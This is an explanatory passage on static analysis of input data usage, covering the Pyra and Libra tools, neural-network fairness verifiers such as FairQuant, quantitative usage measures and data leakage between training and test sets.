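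Much data-science code is in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine blocks of code with their results, and works on *data frames*, which are tables held in memory. In *Static Analysis of Data Transformations in Jupyter Notebooks*, Negrini, Shabadi and Urban (2023) represent this code as a graph of data-frame operations, such as reading a file, selecting a column, filtering rows or joining two tables. They trace their goal of inferring data usage to the 2018 array analysis, and add tracking of which selections of a dataset a program uses.

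The application they implemented is narrower. For each file a notebook reads, it lists the columns that the code accesses or assigns by name. They tried it on one popular Covid-19 notebook from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and data, and it correctly found every column name in the notebook. For one file of daily reports, it listed five columns, including confirmed cases and deaths.

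Such a list could help a person notice a forgotten column, but it does not show which columns the program uses. A program can access a column and then discard the result, or print a whole table without naming any column. Negrini and colleagues also left the proof of soundness to future work. In *Inferring the Shape of Data Frames in R Programs using Abstract Interpretation*, Gerstl, Sihler and Tichy (2026) call the work by Negrini and colleagues a first proof of concept. Their own analysis, run on 33,314 real R scripts, checks for a different error, access to rows or columns that do not exist.

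Lyra's most direct successor is Pyra, which Urban helped to develop. *Introducing Pyra* (Dolcetti, 2025) presented it as a tool for catching misleading charts, unreliable results and obstacles to reproducibility, and *Pyra* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account. Pyra extends Lyra with partial support for popular data-science libraries, including pandas, a Python library for data frames. It infers what kind of data each variable holds and issues 16 kinds of warning, for example when a program averages category codes.

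None of the 16 warnings concerns unused input data. Dolcetti and colleagues mention that analysis only as a feature of Lyra. Pyra does warn about duplicate rows that a program has not removed. This is close to accidental duplication of data, another error that Urban and Müller had planned to study.

Dolcetti and colleagues tested Pyra on 4,375 Kaggle notebooks, after excluding those that define their own functions or classes. It successfully analysed 2,286 of them, or 52%. Most failures came from Python features it does not yet support, such as complex indexing in pandas. A check for unused data built on the same code would have the same limitation.

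## From programs to neural networks

An unused input is a mistake in the grading program, but it can be the goal in a program that screens job applicants. An employer may want gender to have no effect on the decision, and a proof that gender is unused shows that the program meets this requirement. A sound analysis never certifies a program whose decisions depend on gender, but it may fail to certify one whose decisions do not.

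Urban and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks that classify people from tabular data, such as applicants for credit. A *sensitive input* is one on which the decision should not depend, such as age or race, and a network is fair if its sensitive inputs are unused. A trained network always finishes and gives the same answer to the same inputs, so the shorter form of the 2018 definition is enough. In her 2025 summary, Urban writes its negation as a definition of bias:

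$$\text{biased}_i(T) \;\stackrel{\text{def}}{=}\; \exists \sigma, \sigma' \in T:\ \sigma[0] =_{\setminus i} \sigma'[0] \;\wedge\; \sigma[\omega] \neq \sigma'[\omega]$$

where $=_{\setminus i}$ means that two initial states agree on everything except possibly $i$. In other words, the network is biased if two people who differ only in the sensitive input can get different decisions.

The preprint called this property *causal fairness*, a term from earlier work on fairness testing. The version published in 2020 calls it *dependency fairness* because the definition doesn't require a causal model of how a person's characteristics influence one another.

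Urban and colleagues give several reasons why deleting the sensitive column before training is not enough. The network may use a postcode as a proxy for race. Training data covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so a network can be biased on other inputs even if its data was fair. A lender may also have a legitimate reason to consider age in some cases, such as large loans to older people.

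Proxies also limit the definition itself, because a network that never reads race passes the test for race even if it rejects people because of their postcode. The user can declare the postcode sensitive instead, but first has to find out that it is a proxy. Urban and colleagues also call their property stronger than group fairness, which compares outcomes such as approval rates between groups. This is true if the sensitive input is statistically independent of the others. If race and postcode are correlated, a network can pass the test for race and still approve two racial groups at very different rates.

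### Forgetting the sensitive input

The test for bias starts from the dependency semantics, which groups inputs by outcome. We delete the sensitive input from every group and check whether groups with different outcomes now overlap.

Suppose a network denies credit only to people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000. If we ignore age, the region of denied requests covers all amounts above 10,000, and the region of approved requests covers all amounts, since younger people can get any amount. The two regions overlap above 10,000, so for each of these amounts, two people who differ only in age can get different decisions. If the regions did not overlap, the network would be fair.

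Finding the regions takes the most computation. Each hidden node in a network calculates a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. In the common ReLU design, the node is *active* if the sum is positive and passes it on. Otherwise, it is *inactive* and passes on zero. Once we fix the status of every node, the network's output scores are linear functions of the inputs, and we can work out exactly which inputs lead to each class. But $n$ hidden nodes have up to $2^n$ such activation patterns, which is 16 for four nodes and more than a million for 20.

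Many patterns do not correspond to any input. Libra, the tool that Urban and colleagues built, first runs a fast analysis to rule out as many of these as it can, then starts the slow one.

### How Libra analyses a small credit network

The paper's example network has two inputs and two hidden layers with two nodes each. The inputs are the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The user sets two limits. In this example, Libra may pass a region to the computationally intensive analysis only if at most two nodes have an unknown status, and it may not split a region into pieces narrower than 0.25.

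The first analysis works forwards and records only the range of values that each node can take. If a node's range is entirely positive, for instance, the node is always active in that region. Libra splits a region in half when too many nodes remain unknown:

| Requested amount | Nodes with unknown status | What Libra does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | splits the region |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | passes it on |
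| 0.5 to 1 | 4 | splits the region |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | passes it on |
| 0.75 to 1 | more than 2 | sets it aside, because it is too narrow to split |

Libra never splits by age, so every region contains applicants of all ages. Otherwise, the two people who reveal a bias could end up in different regions, and Libra would never compare them. With this restriction, the network is fair overall if and only if it is fair in each region. Libra can therefore check the regions independently on as many processors as are available, which explains the "perfectly parallel" in the title. It can also skip the second analysis for any region where the first finds only one possible class.

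The second analysis works backwards from each class and describes regions with linear constraints. In both regions that Libra passed to it, the same two nodes are always active, so it can analyze these regions together and follow four activation patterns instead of sixteen. It then removes age from the constraints and looks for overlaps between the classes. It proves the network is fair for amounts up to 0.5 and finds bias between 0.54 and 0.75.

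Libra has now analysed 75% of the input space and found bias in 21% of it. The analysis is inconclusive for amounts above 0.75. In Urban's 2025 account of the same example, the bias extends to the maximum amount, so about 47% of the input space is biased.

These percentages assume that all inputs are equally likely. If few people ask for large amounts, the bias affects fewer than 21% of real applicants. Libra can account for this if the user supplies a probability distribution over the inputs. Libra cannot determine whether the bias is intended, so a person has to decide, as with the countries missing from the spreadsheet.

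Libra is sound and, in practice, exact for the regions it analyses. Linear constraints can describe a ReLU network's behaviour without approximation, so an overlap is a real case of bias. The 2018 analyses of ordinary programs could prove only that an input is unused, but Libra can also prove that an input is used.

### Results and later improvements

Urban and colleagues tested Libra on networks trained on popular datasets. They report that it detected bias they had deliberately introduced and could analyse networks with hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of hidden nodes.

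The share of the input space that Libra covers depends on the limits the user sets and on the time and processors available. A user can also restrict the analysis to a narrow question, such as whether the network discriminates by gender among Hispanics over 45. For comparison, Urban and colleagues cite earlier work that also gave definite guarantees, for other fairness criteria, but scaled only to networks with two hidden nodes.

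Urban later improved the forward analysis with two of her doctoral students. She and Denis Mazzucato combined several ways of approximating the nodes' values, which made the analysis over 10% more precise. She and Serge Durand developed a better rule for choosing where to split, which cut the number of regions by a factor of 10 to 100. Urban wrote in 2025 that Libra was still limited to networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden nodes.

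The improved analysis could handle a neural network at Airbus that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Urban used the analysis to prove, among other things, that altitude, within the expected range, does not alter the predicted risk of overrunning the runway. The mathematics is the same as for discrimination, with altitude in place of the sensitive input.

### Newer verifiers

Other researchers have since built tools for the same property. In *DeepGemini*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compute a lower bound on a network's fairness score and report that their method is more efficient and scales better than earlier certification methods.

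*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) handles much larger networks. It takes a set of people and sends two versions of it through the network, for example one in which everyone is male and one in which everyone is female. For each version, it calculates bounds on the output. If the bounds place both outputs on the same side of the decision threshold, the network treats everyone in the set fairly. If they place the outputs on opposite sides, it treats everyone unfairly. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the set and repeats the analysis on each part.

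Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on 32 networks and found that every network treated at least one pair of people unfairly. The largest network had 10,000 hidden nodes and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. FairQuant took 101 seconds to certify 97.6% of that network's inputs as fair with respect to race and the other 2.4% as unfair.

But the number of nodes is a poor guide to difficulty, and that network had only six inputs. For a network with 13 inputs and just 128 hidden nodes, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, FairQuant certified 19% of the input space and left the rest undecided. The undecided share is high partly by design, because once FairQuant has split a set 15 times, it stops as soon as it finds one unfair pair and counts the whole set as undecided.

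Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with a tool called Fairify, which in about half an hour certified little or nothing on most of the networks. They did not run Libra, but they write that it takes several hours for a network with 20 hidden nodes, even on multiple processors, and that the tests of DeepGemini stopped at around 250 hidden nodes. So FairQuant handles larger networks, but Libra gives more detail about bias when it can finish, because it calculates the boundaries of the biased regions. Outside the six-input networks, FairQuant found thousands of unfair pairs but could not certify any region as unfair.

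Tools that verify *robustness*, a more widely studied property, are no substitute because they check only whether small changes to one particular input change its class. Covering everyone would require allowing changes large enough to reach every possible input, and the tool would then try to prove that the network gives every person the same decision.

### How much an input matters

A used input may have a tiny effect or a huge one. To measure the effect, Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, propose two quantities. Let $S$ be the set of pairs of initial and final states of a program, and $\phi$ a function that reads the output from a final state. Then

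$$\text{Outcomes}_i(S) \;\stackrel{\text{def}}{=}\; \sup_{s}\ \bigl|\{\phi(s_\omega) \mid \langle s_0, s_\omega\rangle \in S \wedge s_0 =_{\setminus i} s\}\bigr|$$

This is the largest number of different outputs that changing input $i$ alone can produce. $\text{Range}_i$ is the largest difference between the highest and lowest of these outputs.

Their example is a simple alarm that rates the risk of an aircraft's landing from 0 to 3. It adds the absolute value of the approach angle to the speed and converts the sum into a risk level:

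| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle 1 (well aligned) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Angle −4 (badly aligned) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Changing the speed can produce three different risk levels (the first row), while changing the angle can produce only two (any column), so speed matters more according to Outcomes. But changing the angle can raise the risk from 0 to 3, while changing the speed moves it by at most 2, so the angle matters more according to Range. The user has to choose the measure that suits the purpose.

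In a program without random choices, an input is unused exactly when Outcomes is at most 1, provided that $\phi$ distinguishes all the outcomes, including "never ends". This fails for a program that ignores its input and prints the result of a coin toss, because the input is unused but Outcomes is 2. Neither measure accounts for probabilities, so Outcomes is also 2 for the program that prints its input 99% of the time.

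Over-approximation is safe for both measures, because adding spurious runs can only increase them. The analysis divides the possible outputs into buckets and works backwards from each bucket to the inputs that might lead to it. It then drops input $i$ and counts how many of the resulting regions overlap, much as Libra does with classes. This count is an upper bound on the number of buckets the output can reach when $i$ changes. A count of 1 proves that $i$ is unused only if each bucket contains a single output, because the analysis doesn't detect changes within a bucket.

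The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. When Mazzucato and colleagues let the landing angle take any value from −4 to 4, the analysis gave 3 for both inputs on both measures, because it could not represent that angles to the left and right are equally risky. Analysing negative and positive angles separately fixed this, giving 3 for the angle and 2 for the speed.

They also return to "Growth in a Time of Debt". Norway spent only one year in the group with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, and its economy grew by 10.2% that year. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so Norway's one year counted as much as all the years another country spent in the group. An analysis of unused data would not detect anything, since the calculation uses every number.

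Mazzucato and colleagues wrote a simplified version with eleven growth figures from four countries, each between −20% and 20%, and buckets one percentage point wide. On both measures, the analysis gave 10 for the Norwegian figure, 5 for each Portuguese figure, 3 for each American and 2 for each British.

We should treat these numbers as a rough ranking, because they do not quite fit the program as printed. Portugal and the US have three figures each, so each figure has a weight of one twelfth and can move the average by 3.3 points. A British figure can move it by 2.5 points. The reported values of 3 and 2 are therefore too low to be upper bounds. Norway's figure does stand out, because it has a weight of one quarter and can move the average by 10 points. Mazzucato and colleagues treat its influence as an error, though Rogoff defended the weighting. The public argument also depended on a different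 group, the one above 90%.

The same framework can deal with running time, which the 2018 definition ignores as long as the program finishes, by adding a counter for loop iterations and treating it as the output. Urban reports that she, Mazzucato and others used this approach to prove that the cryptographic library S2N-Bignum is immune to timing attacks, in which an attacker works out secret data from how long a calculation takes. Their implementation builds on the 2018 usage analysis.

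Mazzucato and colleagues suggest extending their measures to fairness in neural networks. Their Outcomes measure would add little for a network that only approves or denies credit, because its value could only be 1 (fair) or 2 (biased). The share of the input space in which Libra finds bias is more informative for such a network.

### Keeping training and test data apart

In her 2025 summary, Urban describes fairness of neural networks as a special case of the original definition, and quantitative usage as a generalisation that covers how much input data is used, not just whether it is used.

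She describes a third branch, developed with collaborators at Microsoft Research, as a generalisation to multi-dimensional variables, such as tables. It concerns *data leakage*, which occurs when information from a machine-learning model's test data gets into its training data. The model then performs better in tests than it will in practice. For example, a script might rescale a column by its average over the whole dataset before splitting the rows into training and test data. Every training row then depends slightly on the test rows. The analysis aims to prove that the two sets are independent, which again means proving that a computation does not use certain data.
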